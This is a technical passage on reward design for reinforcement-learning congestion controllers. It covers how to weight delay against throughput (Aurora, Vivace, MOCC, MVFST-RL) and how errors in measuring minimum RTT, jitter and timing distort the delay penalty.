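On the link that alternates between 1,000 and 3,000 packets per second, if a sender keeps a fixed window between 50 and 150 packets, each added packet raises throughput by 20 packets per second in the fast phase. That is 10 on average, which adds 100 points to the reward. The packet also adds 1 ms of delay in the slow phase, or 0.5 ms on average over time, which subtracts 0.0005 × b points. The gain and the penalty are equal when b is 200,000, so the weight must be larger than that before the sender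 gives up throughput to reduce delay.

Aurora's penalty coefficient is 1,000. With that weight, raising the window from 50 to 150 packets adds 10,000 points to the reward for throughput and subtracts 50 for delay, so throughput outweighs delay by 200 to one.

Both the gain and the penalty are proportional to the number of added packets, so the best fixed window is 150 for any coefficient below 200,000 and 50 for any coefficient above it. No linear weight makes 100 the single best window. A designer who wants that compromise needs a penalty that grows faster than linearly with delay. For example, the best window is 100 when the penalty is 2,000,000 times the square of the queuing delay in seconds.

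A trained agent can shrink its window after the link slows down, so it has better options than a fixed window and a different break-even point. The fixed-window figure is still a useful check because it takes a minute to work out and reveals a coefficient that is wrong by a factor of 200.

### Why Aurora kept latency low on fast links

Jay and colleagues tested Aurora on emulated links of 1 to 128 megabits per second, with buffers of 1,000 packets. It used nearly all of each link, with latency far below CUBIC's and comparable to Vivace's. At 128 megabits per second, a full buffer adds about 94 ms, and the penalty for that delay would be less than 0.1% of the points for throughput. This arithmetic alone suggests that Aurora would ignore queues on fast links, but it did not.

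The reward's weights affect the agent only during training. Afterwards, the neural network maps its inputs to a change in rate. Those inputs are ratios and a gradient, which don't depend on the speed of the link. One link in the training range carries 200 packets per second with a base RTT of 500 ms, so its BDP is 100 packets, the same as the example link's. A queue of 200 packets raises its RTT to 1,500 ms, so the latency ratio is 3 and the sender loses 1,000 of its 2,000 throughput points. Training on such links teaches the agent to slow down when the ratio reaches 3. A queue of 200 packets on the example link also gives a ratio of 3, so the agent slows down there too, although the reward would deduct only 0.5%.

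In the slides for their paper, Jay and colleagues single out these scale-free inputs as the key design choice for robustness. Their tests varied the links but not the inputs, so the results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

If a designer copies Aurora's coefficients but trains on fast links, the penalty will therefore barely affect what the agent learns. *Fair-Aurora* (Mbrice and Liu, 2026) avoided this by copying the training ranges as well. Its reproduction used 93.8% of a simulated link that switched between 20 and 40 megabits per second, against 65.5% for CUBIC. The paper lists no latencies for that test, so it confirms only the throughput half of the original result.

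Latency ratios can also be unreliable when the base latency is small. Aurora did badly on links with 1 ms of latency because packet processing in the emulator added about 1 ms of noise that the training simulator lacked. That much noise can double the latency ratio even when the queue is empty. Mazilu and colleagues found that newer learned controllers also struggle outside their training conditions. Orca has trouble with bandwidths even slightly above its training range. Astraea copes well with unfamiliar bandwidths and RTTs but loses its fairness under those conditions.

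### Training one agent on very different links

Sivakumar and colleagues gave up on a linear reward for MVFST-RL because, when an agent trains on many links, a single linear weight has to suit them all. Suppose throughput is in megabytes per second, delay is in milliseconds, and the designer wants a queue of 400 packets to cancel half the reward for full throughput. On the example link, that requires a β of 1.5/200, or 0.0075. On a link a tenth as fast, it requires 0.15/2,000, or 0.000075, a hundred times less.

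The logarithmic reward they used instead has a β of 0.75, but the effect of β depends heavily on which delay goes inside the logarithm. On the alternating link, with RTT inside, the best fixed window is 150 packets for any β below 1, so 0.75 favours throughput. With queuing delay inside, as in MVFST-RL, the best window at 0.75 is 50 packets. The 150-packet window becomes the better choice only if β falls below about 0.07 with the tiny constant MVFST-RL adds to the delay, or 0.21 with a constant of half a millisecond. A designer who reuses a β from another controller therefore needs to check which delay it applies to.

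Even with logarithms, rewards varied much more on some networks than on others, and an agent that maximises the average can concentrate on those networks and neglect the rest. *Automatic Curriculum Generation for Learning Adaptation in Networking* (2022), which introduced the *Genet* training method, gives an idea of the possible imbalance. It reports one controller's scores on three real paths under one fixed reward.

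| Throughput (megabits/s) | 90th-percentile latency (ms) | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 180.5 | 56 | 152 |
| 4.9 | 1,180 | −440 |
| 0.2 | 6,381 | −3,178 |

A 5% improvement on the slowest path would add more to the total than the entire reward from the fastest one.

MVFST-RL keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the reward for each training network. It subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so that every network has a similar influence on training. This doesn't change the weight of delay relative to throughput. If the delay penalty is 1% of the throughput term on some network, dividing the whole reward by a constant keeps it at 1%. The method also needs enough data from each network to estimate the two statistics. Sivakumar and colleagues had only six training networks, and they note that the scheme wouldn't scale to many randomised ones. It would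 fail in Aurora's training, which draws new link properties for each episode.

Training for MVFST-RL used 40 parallel senders, each making 30-second transfers on a randomly chosen emulated network. On the six training networks, MVFST-RL tended to have lower throughput and lower delay than the fastest hand-written controllers. On an emulated path from Nepal to India, it had slightly higher throughput and much lower delay than an agent choosing the same kinds of actions at random.

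It did badly on a seventh network that it hadn't trained on. That network had a base RTT of 20 ms and a one-packet buffer, whereas the training networks had RTTs of at least 54 ms and buffers of at least 14 packets. The failure is therefore better evidence of a narrow training set than of a poor choice of β. Sivakumar and colleagues had not yet explored how other values of β would change the balance between throughput and delay, so their results show that 0.75 is workable but not that it is best.

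### Normalising each term

A designer can also change the exchange rate between throughput and delay by rescaling them separately. In MOCC, Ma and colleagues turn each measurement into a score between 0 and 1. The throughput score is throughput divided by capacity, the latency score is base latency divided by measured latency, and the loss score is the share of packets that arrive. The reward is a weighted sum of the three scores, with weights that add up to 1. The next table gives the reward on the example link, assuming no losses, for the two weightings they used in their main tests.

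| Window (packets) | 0.8 throughput, 0.1 latency, 0.1 loss | 0.1 throughput, 0.8 latency, 0.1 loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 300 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| 500 | 0.92 | 0.36 |

Windows of half, one, three and five BDPs get these same scores on a link of any speed and length, so a weight chosen on one link sets the same tradeoff on another. The scores still switch abruptly on the alternating link. With equal weights on throughput and latency, fixed windows of 50 and 150 packets tie, and both score higher than every window between them.

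*Towards Fair and Efficient Learning-based Congestion Control* (2024), which introduced Astraea, takes a similar approach. Astraea's designers first set the coefficients so that all the terms had similar ranges, then searched extensively for a combination that worked across many networks. Similar ranges are a sensible starting point, but they don't determine how much delay should matter, since a phone call and a file download could use the same normalised terms with very different weights.

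Chae, Lim and colleagues, in *ACKurate-DQN*, tried to avoid choosing a weight. Their reward is current throughput divided by an estimate of the path's maximum. They argue that it penalises delay implicitly, because a growing queue lowers throughput. But on a steady link with one sender, windows of 100, 300 and 500 packets all give the same throughput. In their simulations, the controller used at least 95% of the link at every speed, while an earlier learned controller fell to 80% at one of them. Average RTT rose modestly, but the buffer held only 1.5 BDPs, which limited how much it could rise. Normalising throughput makes rewards comparable between links, but the designer still has to choose a weight for delay.

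Outside a simulator, normalised terms rely on estimates of capacity and base RTT. These estimates can go out of date when the network changes, and Mazilu and colleagues warn that they can then mislead the policy.

### Allowing for other senders

Vivace's latency weight, b = 900, comes from a theorem. Dong and colleagues proved that if n Vivace senders share a link of capacity C, in megabits per second, they settle at rates that leave no queue as long as

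b ≥ t × n²⁻ᵗ × Cᵗ⁻¹,

where t is the exponent on the sending rate in Vivace's utility.

To derive this bound, suppose the n senders fill the link exactly, each at a rate of C/n. If one sender speeds up slightly, each extra megabit per second raises the first term of its utility by t × (C/n)ᵗ⁻¹ and makes RTT grow by 1/C seconds per second. Vivace multiplies that growth by b and by the sender's own rate, so the penalty is b × (C/n) × (1/C), or b/n. The sender gains nothing by speeding up if b/n is at least t × (C/n)ᵗ⁻¹. Multiplying both sides by n gives the bound b ≥ n × t × (C/n)ᵗ⁻¹.

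Dong and colleagues chose t = 0.9 and wanted the guarantee to cover 1,000 senders on a link of 1,000 megabits per second. With those values, n²⁻ᵗ is about 1,995 and Cᵗ⁻¹ is about 0.501. Their product is 1,000, and multiplying by 0.9 gives 900.

The required weight grows slightly faster than the number of senders because each sender is penalized only for the delay to its own packets. With 1,000 senders, each sends a thousandth of the traffic, so its penalty covers only about a thousandth of the total delay from a longer queue. A single sender on the example link needs a b of only about 0.65. It needs more than zero because Vivace rewards the sending rate, which can keep rising after the link is full.

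A weight far above the minimum does no harm if senders measure RTT growth accurately, as the theorem assumes, but it can do a great deal of harm on a noisy link.

### Too large a weight

Suppose a lone Vivace sender on the example link compares rates 5% above and 5% below 24 megabits per second, over intervals of 50 ms. The throughput term differs by only 1.6. If jitter makes RTT appear to rise by 1 ms during one interval, the measured gradient is 0.02, which is enough to pass Vivace's noise filter. With b = 900, the resulting penalty is 432, which far outweighs the difference in throughput, so the jitter determines which rate scores higher. With b = 2, the penalty for the same jitter is about 1.

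Dong and colleagues tried both weights on the recorded Verizon LTE connection, where a b of 900 had given the lowest throughput of all the senders they tested. Lowering b to 2 raised throughput, but the sender still had 26.3% less throughput than TCP Vegas, with 39.0% less latency. With b at zero, it had 17.7% more throughput than Vegas and 21.6% more latency. Raising the weight from 0 to 2 therefore roughly halved the latency and reduced throughput by 37%. The smaller weight gives a weaker guarantee against queuing than 900 does. By the formula, a b of 2 prevents a queue for only two senders on a 10 megabit per second link. Dong and colleagues considered this acceptable because cellular networks usually allocate capacity in a way that makes competition between many flows less likely.

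A trained agent can respond to an excessive penalty by leaving the link idle. With 0.8 of MOCC's weight on latency, a sender that transmits almost nothing scores 0.90 on any link, because it has no queue and no losses. The example link, when full, scores less than that once the queuing delay exceeds about 7 ms. Early in training, the agent usually can't fill the link without occasionally exceeding this delay, so it may learn to send almost nothing. It may then rarely try better policies and keep sending almost nothing.

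The loss coefficient can have a similar effect. Mbrice and Liu retrained Aurora with its loss coefficient raised from 2,000 to 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000, then ran each version against an unmodified Aurora. The three versions got 2.5, 1.3 and 1.1 megabits per second respectively, and the unmodified one got 1.1, 2.2 and 2.4 against them. The link stayed equally busy because the unmodified Aurora used the capacity that the more cautious sender left free. If the cautious sender had been alone on the link, that capacity would have gone unused. Each version comes from a single training run, so the sharp change between 4,000 and 8,000 may be partly due to chance.

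### Three weightings under traffic policing

In *Unleashing Automated Congestion Control Customization in the Wild*, Cohen, Gloukhenki and colleagues (2025) varied the weights and kept the rest of the system fixed. Most of them work at Compira Labs, which has run a configurable version of Vivace for six years. A program in the cloud adjusts Vivace's constants, including its penalties for delay and loss, typically every 10 to 20 minutes. It keeps the changes that raise a separate reward, which the designers write for each service.

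For this experiment, the reward was

α × average throughput − β × 75th-percentile RTT − γ × average loss.

The Pacifist weighting emphasised low RTT and low loss, Aggressive emphasised throughput, and Moderate lay in between. The program learned Vivace's constants for each weighting over 12 hours, and the team then measured the results for four hours.

The traffic imitated short videos on an emulated network with traffic policing, which some Internet providers use to limit heavy senders. A common policing method gives a connection tokens at a fixed rate and throttles it when they run out. Conditions are good until then, when loss and delay rise sharply without warning.

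As intended, RTT, loss and throughput were all lowest for Pacifist and highest for Aggressive, with Moderate in between. All three had lower RTTs than BBR. BBR had higher throughput than Pacifist and Moderate, and Aggressive overtook it only among the faster transfers. But BBR's advantage came from small files. For files of at least 600 kilobytes, which made up over 40% of the data, even Pacifist roughly matched BBR's throughput.

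This is good evidence that reward weights steer a real controller in the direction a designer intends, but weaker evidence about the delay weight in particular, because Pacifist changed the emphasis on delay and loss together. The constants the program learned suggest that loss mattered more here, since they capped the sending rate after start-up and made Vivace highly sensitive to loss. For TikTok videos in Southeast Asia, where buffers are deep and mobile links lose packets for many reasons, the same program made Vivace sensitive to delay and tolerant of loss. The right penalty inside the controller depended on both the network and what the designers wanted.

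### A procedure

1. **State an exchange rate.** Decide how much throughput a given saving in delay is worth, in units that a user or operator would understand. For game downloads, Cohen and colleagues give the example of a reward in which an extra megabit per second is worthwhile only if it adds less than 0.1 percentage points of loss. Where a service measures user satisfaction, the designer can estimate the rate from data. TikTok's satisfaction scores arrived only once a day, so the team built a faster substitute from the network measurements that correlated best with them, including median RTT. For the steps below, suppose that saving 10 ms of queuing delay is worth 5% of a link's capacity.

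2. **Compute the break-even point on each kind of link.** On the alternating link, a window of 150 packets instead of 50 delivers an extra 50% of average capacity and adds 50 ms of average delay. That is 10% for every 10 ms, which is more than the 5% the designer asks for, so the longer queue is the right choice there. On the example link with window errors of 20 packets, aiming for 120 instead of 80 gains 20% for 10 ms, so the sender should aim high. If these answers look wrong to the designer, the exchange rate needs changing before any training starts.

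3. **Normalise.** In Aurora's units, 5% for 10 ms means a latency coefficient of 100,000 on the example link but 10,000 on a link a tenth as fast. Dividing throughput by capacity removes the difference, and the reward becomes throughput / capacity − 0.005 × queuing delay in milliseconds. A queue of 400 packets then costs 1 on the example link and 10 on the slower one, so the slow link could still dominate the average. Scaling rewards separately for each kind of link, as MVFST-RL does, corrects that.

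4. **Sweep the weight.** Train with several weights on both sides of the computed one, each a fixed multiple of the last, and repeat each training run with different random seeds. Mbrice and Liu also swept a fairness penalty, and its largest weight produced the least fair result, so the sweep should extend far enough to find where performance turns down.

The designer shouldn't choose between sets of weights by comparing their rewards, because changing the weights changes the scale of the reward. *Deep Adaptive Rate Allocation in Volatile Heterogeneous Wireless Networks* (2026) describes a random search over six weights that selected a throughput weight about 2.5 times the delay weight. The search scored each candidate set partly by its average reward. If that average uses the candidate's own weights, a candidate can score well just by having a large throughput weight.

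A poor result can also come from the training method. Tessler, Shpigelman and colleagues (2021) found in *Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control* that the algorithm used to train Aurora failed in all their tests with many senders, so no choice of weight would have made it work there.

Sweeping over weights is slow. Ma and colleagues needed more than an hour to retrain Aurora for a new weighting. MOCC takes the weights as an input and is trained on 36 weightings, so one model can cover the whole range. It adapted to a new weighting in 288 seconds.

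5. **Plot throughput against delay.** Make a separate plot for each kind of link, with one point for each run. Ma and colleagues plotted 60-second runs and drew an ellipse around each controller's points, which shows how much its results vary. Discard any weight whose results another weight beats on both measures. The rest form what Tessler and colleagues call a Pareto front, along which a gain in throughput costs some delay, and the exchange rate picks a point on it. In one of Jay and colleagues' tests, for instance, Aurora had 4.2% more throughput than Copa and 16% more latency. Under a logarithmic reward with total latency inside, Copa is the better choice for any β above about 0.28. If the points gather at the two ends of the front with nothing between them, the penalty is probably acting as a switch, and a finer sweep won't fill the gap. A penalty that rises more steeply with delay might.

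## Measuring delay so that the penalty falls on queuing

A delay penalty is supposed to discourage queuing, but the sender measures RTT, which also includes propagation time, delays inside radio links and computers, and any queuing of ACKs on the return path. To estimate queuing delay, most designs take the current RTT and subtract the lowest one the sender has observed, so an error in either number changes the penalty.

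Such an error can change what the agent learns, because it affects the reward. It can also change how the agent behaves after training, because the same measurement is usually one of its inputs. A designer who trains in a simulator can remove the error from the reward by using the simulator's true base RTT. The inputs should still contain the sender's own estimate, because the true value won't be available on a real path.

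### A minimum recorded behind someone else's queue

Suppose a new flow joins the example link while other senders keep 200 packets in the queue. Every packet it sends has an RTT of at least 150 ms, so it records that as its minimum instead of 50 ms. The table shows how this affects a ratio penalty with a free margin, which leaves RTTs unpenalized up to γ = 1.25 times the minimum. The last row shows the opposite error, which occurs when a route gets longer.

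| Situation | True base RTT (ms) | Recorded minimum (ms) | RTT without penalty, up to (ms) | Queuing delay without penalty, up to (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct estimate | 50 | 50 | 62.5 | 12.5 |
| Flow joined behind a 100 ms queue | 50 | 150 | 187.5 | 137.5 |
| Route became 50 ms longer | 100 | 50 | 62.5 | None |

The new flow can let the queue grow from 200 packets to 275 before its reward starts to fall. Aurora's reward doesn't depend on a minimum latency, but its latency ratio does, and for the new flow that ratio would be 1 when it should be 3.

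Designers of delay-based senders have long known about this error. *Common Problems in Delay-Based Congestion Control Algorithms* (Rodríguez-Pérez, Herrería-Alonso and colleagues, 2011) reviews it under the name persistent congestion. Its main example is FAST, a form of TCP in which each sender tries to keep a fixed number of packets, α, in the queue. If n such flows already share a link of capacity C, a new one overestimates its base RTT by about nα/C, according to *The persistent congestion problem of FAST-TCP* (2014). With ten flows on the example link and an α of 20, the error is 100 ms.

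The new flow then tries to add 20 packets to a queue it can't detect. If the other ten have correct estimates, the queuing delay settles at 137 ms, and the new flow gets 540 packets per second while the others get 146 each. If all eleven estimates were correct, each flow would get 182 and the delay would be 110 ms. *The quest for LEDBAT fairness* (2010) describes the same fault in LEDBAT, a protocol for background transfers. The second flow to arrive includes the first flow's queue in its base delay, so it aims for twice the intended delay. The queue never empties, so the second flow never measures the true base delay.

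Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues expect the problem to be uncommon where loss-based traffic shares the link, because those senders back off after a loss and let the queue empty. However, a lone sender that halves its window after each loss, as older versions of TCP do, empties the queue only if the buffer holds no more than one BDP. On the example link, its window would fall from 500 packets to 250, leaving 150 in the queue.

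### Draining the queue to measure the path

A minimum that is too high corrects itself as soon as one packet finds the queue empty, so the usual remedy is to empty the queue on purpose. In one proposal that Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues review, a new flow pauses once its rate has settled. The pause has to work within about one RTT, before the other senders notice the free capacity and fill it. For FAST flows with equal base RTTs, this requires a base RTT of more than

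nα√(1 + 4n) / 2C,

which is 320 ms for the ten flows in the example.

Another proposal avoids the pause by having the new flow raise its rate slightly, work out n and C from the change in RTT, and subtract nα/C from its minimum RTT. In a comparison with eight flows, this method gave fair shares on paths of any length, while pausing worked only on long ones. But it assumes that every sender keeps the same number of packets in the queue, and a designer can't count on that with a mixture of trained agents and CUBIC.

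BBR is designed so that its senders drain the queue together. In the current IETF draft, *BBR* (2026), a sender that has seen no lower RTT for five seconds cuts its data in flight to half its estimated BDP for at least 200 ms and at least one round trip. All BBR senders use the same five-second interval, which helps their drains overlap. Halving throughput for 0.2 seconds in every five reduces it by 2% overall. A web page or a video that arrives in chunks often has natural pauses that let the sender measure the minimum RTT without this cut. *A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition* (2025) describes the original BBR as waiting ten seconds before making a similar cut.

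Suppose a lone BBR sender on the example link has 300 packets in flight and a recorded minimum of 150 ms. Its estimated BDP is 300 packets, and cutting the packets in flight to half of that, 150, still leaves 50 in the queue. But RTT falls to 75 ms, which lowers the estimated BDP to 150. Cutting to half of that, 75 packets, empties the queue, and BBR measures the true minimum of 50 ms. If the queued packets come from CUBIC senders, BBR's cuts don't empty the queue because those senders keep it full.

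A trained agent has little reason to learn to drain the queue if its reward uses the recorded minimum RTT. With γ at 1.25 and a recorded minimum of 150 ms, a window of 300 packets earns the full reward of 1. If the agent drains the queue, it gives up some throughput and discovers the true base RTT, after which the same window earns only 0.42. Shrinking the window to 125 packets only brings the reward back to 1. The designer can make the drain a fixed rule outside the policy, or use the true base RTT in the training reward. With the true value, the window of 300 earns 0.42 from the start, so the agent can raise its reward by detecting the queue and shrinking its window.

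### A minimum that is too low

When a new route raises the base RTT from 50 to 100 ms, the recorded minimum stays at 50 ms, so the RTT is twice the minimum even with an empty queue.

Under the ratio penalty with γ at 1.25, the reward for filling the link falls from 1 to 0.625. The correct window, now 200 packets, still earns the highest reward, because every window that leaves the queue empty loses the same fraction of its reward. The error does more damage when the ratio is an input to the agent, because a policy that has learned to slow down at a ratio of 2 will keep slowing down without lowering the ratio. Copa's target rate, which is inversely proportional to the measured queuing delay, would drop to 40 packets per second, 2% of the link's capacity, until Copa replaced its old minimum RTT.

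The remedy is to let the minimum expire, but the designer has to choose how long to keep it. If it expires quickly, a sender that keeps a standing queue soon loses the true base RTT and mistakes queuing delay for propagation delay. Keeping it longer prolongs the time that a sender whose route has become longer underuses the link. BBR keeps its minimum for ten seconds, which in most cases is long enough to cover two drains, so each drain starts from a good estimate of the BDP.

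In 2011, Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues considered route changes a minor concern in practice. They may matter more now. The IETF draft mentions low-orbit satellites and phones that change cells, both of which can switch a flow between paths with very different base RTTs. It suggests that a sender able to detect or predict such a switch might drain the queue immediately instead of waiting for the next scheduled drain, but leaves this to future experiments.

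### Queues on the return path

RTT also includes any time ACKs spend in queues. Such delay is common on home connections, where uploading a large file can fill the slow uplink's queue and hold up the ACKs for a download. The download's sender has almost no control over that queue, but an RTT penalty still lowers the sender's reward.

Suppose a sender running FAST with an α of 10 has the example link to itself. Normally, it fills the link and causes 5 ms of queuing delay. If a queue on the return path adds 15 ms, the sender responds as if its own data caused this delay and slows to 10/0.015, or 667 packets per second, which leaves two thirds of the link idle.

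If the packets carry timestamps, the sender can measure the two directions separately. LEDBAT does this and responds only to delay on the way to the receiver. A constant difference between the two computers' clocks cancels out, but the clocks need to run at the same speed.

Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues show that FAST still sends too slowly when the return queuing delay is subtracted from RTT. The full correction leaves RTT unchanged and adds that delay to the base RTT. The same correction applies to a reward that penalises packets in flight above the estimated BDP. For example, a fully used link with 15 ms of return queuing delay and no forward queue might have 130 packets in flight. The reward would count 30 of them as queued with a base RTT of 50 ms, but would correctly count none with the corrected base of 65 ms.

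### Jitter from radio links and computers

RTT also fluctuates when no queue is growing. Dong and colleagues blame this jitter for Vivace-Latency ranking last in throughput on the LTE recording, and Jay and colleagues blame about 1 ms of it for Aurora's poor results on 1 ms links.

If the noise affects each packet independently, averaging removes most of it. Vivace fits a line to all the RTTs in a monitor interval instead of comparing the first packet with the last. Suppose the example link delivers 100 packets in a 50 ms interval, and each RTT has a random error of about 1 ms. Comparing the first and last packets gives a typical error of 0.028 in the gradient, nearly three times the 0.01 that Vivace's filter ignores. Fitting a line reduces the typical error to 0.007.

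Cellular delays behave differently. *Seeing Through the Fog* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traced them on commercial 4G and 5G networks. When a block of data arrives damaged, the network resends it and holds back everything that arrived after it to keep the packets in order. The first layer of recovery takes about 8 ms. If it fails, a second layer takes 60 to 120 ms. On the example link, these delays would look like queues of 16 packets and 120 to 240 packets, respectively. When someone carried a 5G phone through city streets, a median of 5.5% of download blocks and 8% of upload blocks needed retransmission. Uploads also wait for the base station's permission to transmit.

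Liu and colleagues argue that general noise filters can't handle these delays well, because the delays follow the radio network's rules and aren't random. Their system, Gandalf, reads diagnostic messages from the phone's modem, identifies which packets a retransmission held up, and subtracts the delay. For uploads, it also filters out variation at the frequency with which the phone requests permission to send.

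| Network and direction | Copa's throughput with Gandalf | Vivace's throughput with Gandalf |
|---|---|---|
| 5G download | 7.5 times | 9.5 times |
| 5G upload | 2.8 times | 2.2 times |
| 4G download | 6.3 times | 5.3 times |
| 4G upload | 3.8 times | 2.9 times |

Delay rose by about 10% at most, which is strong evidence that radio delays, rather than a cautious weighting of delay, were holding both senders back. Neither sender is a trained agent, but a reward that penalizes RTT would penalize the same radio delays. This correction needs access to the modem's diagnostics, so a designer can't rely on it everywhere.

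Severe jitter can also make a correct minimum RTT misleading. *BBRv2+* (2021) tested BBR and its second version on a path with a 40 ms RTT and a very large buffer, adding random delay to the packets. Throughput started to fall sharply once the added delay averaged about 40 ms. This is partly because the original version allows twice the estimated BDP in flight, which is enough to fill the link only while the average RTT is at most twice the minimum.

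Noise from the computers themselves matters most on short paths. Adding 1 ms of noise to Aurora's training simulator might teach the agent to ignore real queuing as well, because Aurora's latency input is a ratio. That ratio is 2 both for 1 ms of noise on a 1 ms path and for 50 ms of queuing on a 50 ms path. A designer could give the agent the minimum RTT as an extra input, though the agent might then cope less well with unfamiliar paths. Another option is to ignore the first millisecond above the minimum, which on the example link would hide a queue of only two packets.

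### Which statistic to penalise

A monitor interval contains many RTT measurements, and the designer has to combine them into one number. The table gives the delay above the base RTT for 100 packets on the example link in three situations.

| Situation | Mean (ms) | 95th percentile (ms) | Maximum (ms) | Minimum (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty queue, one 8 ms radio retransmission | 0.7 | 5.5 | 8 | 0 |
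| Standing queue of 10 packets | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Empty queue, then all 100 packets in one burst | 24.8 | 47 | 49.5 | 0 |

The maximum and the 95th percentile are both higher for the radio retransmission than for the standing queue, although the sender can reduce only the queue. The mean is higher for the queue. The minimum is zero unless a queue lasts for the whole interval, so it is the best choice for a designer who wants to penalise only standing queues. But it gives no penalty for the burst, which would delay a phone call by up to 50 ms.

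Aurora uses mean latencies for both the current value and the base in its latency ratio. This protects the base from a single false low reading, but the base is too high if every interval so far has included some queuing. Sivakumar and colleagues penalise the maximum delay in each 100 ms window. To reduce noise from brief spikes, they also follow Copa in computing a "standing" RTT, the lowest RTT over roughly the last half of a round trip.

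Orca and Canopy use a smoothed RTT, a running average that gives the newest sample a small weight. With TCP's standard weight of one eighth, an average that includes 100 ms of queuing still includes 51 ms five samples after the queue has drained. If the sender takes a sample from every ACK, this lag is only a few milliseconds on the example link. If it takes one sample per round trip, the reward keeps penalizing the agent for several round trips after the queue has drained.

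One ACK can also cover several packets, so the sender must choose which packet to measure the RTT from. The IETF draft has BBR use the most recently sent packet, because the RTTs of earlier ones include time spent waiting for the receiver to send the ACK. TCP's retransmission timer usually uses the earliest packet, because overestimating the RTT is safer for a timer than underestimating it. A reward meant to penalize queuing should use the most recently sent packet, as BBR does.

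### When the penalty arrives

Even a perfect RTT measurement lags behind changes to the window. Suppose a sender on the example link has a window of 300 packets and halves it. For the next 150 ms, every ACK that arrives is for a packet sent before the change, so the ACKs still show an RTT of 150 ms. An agent that acts every 50 ms and looks only at RTT could halve the window twice more in that time, leaving about 37 packets in flight on a link that needs 100.

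Sivakumar and colleagues address this by including the agent's recent actions in its inputs, so it can account for a cut that hasn't shown up in the RTT yet. Their agent also has a memory, and performed markedly worse without it. Aurora's inputs leave out past actions but cover several monitor intervals. When Jay and colleagues varied the number of intervals, an agent with two eventually did about as well as one with ten, but an agent with one didn't reach that level during training.

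The time the agent takes to choose an action adds to the delay. Many training systems make the sender wait for the decision. On an emulated path from California to Mexico, Sivakumar and colleagues found that waiting 25 ms for each decision reduced the data sent by 1.1%, and waiting 50 ms by 11.4%. Their system lets the sender keep using the old window until the new one is ready, so part of each interval's delay comes from the previous action. This is another reason to include past actions in the inputs.

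The discount factor must be high enough for the agent to learn from a penalty that arrives after this delay. With 50 ms steps and a full buffer on the example link, a change in rate first affects the measured RTT five steps later. A discount factor of 0.99 keeps 95% of that penalty's weight, 0.5 keeps 3%, and 0 keeps none. This fits Jay and colleagues' test of the same three values, in which Aurora failed to learn only at 0. They stopped that run early when it exceeded its time budget, but more time would probably not have helped, because the agent was learning only from the reward in the same step, which mostly reflects earlier actions.

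The discount factor applies per step, so its effect in seconds depends on step length. At 0.99, a penalty loses half its weight after 69 steps, which is 3.4 seconds with 50 ms steps but 0.7 seconds with 10 ms steps. Shortening the steps from 50 to 10 ms therefore requires a discount factor of about 0.998 to keep the same half-life in seconds.

Vivace reduces the confusion between actions by scoring each interval on the packets sent during it, after those packets have been acknowledged or lost. The sender still needs to value later rewards. If it transmits at double the example link's capacity for 50 ms, it leaves 100 packets in the queue. Packets sent in the next interval wait 50 ms behind them, even if the sender has returned to the correct rate.

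### Controllers with a false minimum

*CCLab* directly tested how much an error in the minimum RTT matters. It trained a reinforcement learning agent as an adversary that altered the minimum RTT a controller receives, by up to 5% in one version and up to 50% in another. The adversary aimed to lower link utilization and was penalized if queuing delay fell below its normal level. Without that penalty, a controller that had only traded throughput for a shorter queue could appear to have failed. The table gives averages over three runs on each of 14 simulated links with changing capacity.

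| Controller | Link use, true minimum (%) | Link use, ±5% (%) | Link use, ±50% (%) | Queuing delay, true minimum (ms) | Queuing delay, ±5% (ms) | Queuing delay, ±50% (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | 81.4 | 80.5 | 73.7 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Canopy | 94.3 | 94.2 | 91.7 | 19.2 | 20.3 | 22.2 |
| BBR | 81.5 | 76.9 | 66.8 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| Vegas | 70.9 | 70.8 | 60.3 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

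The two learned controllers, Orca and Canopy, lost less throughput than the hand-written ones when the error was large. On recorded real-world links, the 50% error again reduced throughput most for Vegas and BBR, by about 11 and 7 percentage points, compared with 4 for Orca and 1 for Canopy.

With an error of at most 5%, the 95th percentile of Orca's queuing delay rose from 12.5 to 19 ms, an increase that the averages don't show. On a phone call, that might matter more than the 1% of link use Orca lost. Canopy's strong result may also be partly due to its longer queue, which can keep the link busy when a low minimum makes the controller too cautious.

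The largest error changed Canopy's average queuing delay by only 3 ms, while Canopy and Orca, which share a reward formula, differed by 15 ms. In this test, differences in how the two controllers were built and trained affected queuing delay much more than the accuracy of the minimum did.

The test covers only some of the errors described in this section. The route change in the earlier example made the minimum 50% too low, which is just within the adversary's range, but the flow that joined behind a standing queue had a minimum three times the true value, which is outside it. The adversary also altered the inputs of controllers that were already trained, so the results don't show what an agent would learn if its reward contained the same errors throughout training.

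### Reading the queue directly

In a data centre, one operator owns both the computers and the switches between them, so a controller there can read the queues directly. Ruffy, Przystupa and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Iroko*, built an emulator for training such controllers. A central agent receives each switch port's buffer occupancy, use and number of active flows, and sets how fast every computer may send. For each computer, the reward is

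bandwidth / maximum bandwidth − w × (queue / maximum queue)² − a penalty for unequal shares,

where w is the number of network interfaces. It contains no RTT, so distance, jitter and return queues can't distort it. With one sender and w at 1, windows of 100, 300 and 500 packets on the example link would score 1, 0.75 and 0. Because the queue is squared, each added packet costs more than the last, whereas under the ratio and logarithmic forms it costs less.

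Ruffy and colleagues tried three training algorithms on a small network with a single 10-megabit-per-second bottleneck. All three earned more reward than New Vegas, a delay-based TCP, and kept the queue short. DCTCP, a hand-written protocol in which switches mark packets when a queue grows, did best overall. On a larger network with 16 computers, the most successful of the three algorithms settled on a very low sending rate. So an agent trained with accurate queue lengths can still avoid queues by leaving the network mostly idle.

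Ruffy and colleagues assume that real switches can report these figures reliably. On the Internet, a sender would need help from routers that other companies own. Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues describe two such proposals. In one, each router adds the time a packet waited to a field in the packet. In the other, the first packet of each flow gets priority and skips the queue, so it measures the true base RTT.

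Direct readings don't solve the timing problem either. Iroko's agent acted every half second. In that time, a 10 megabit per second link forwards over 400 full-size packets, so a queue can form and clear between one action and the next. Ruffy and colleagues found it nearly impossible to tell which action had caused which result.

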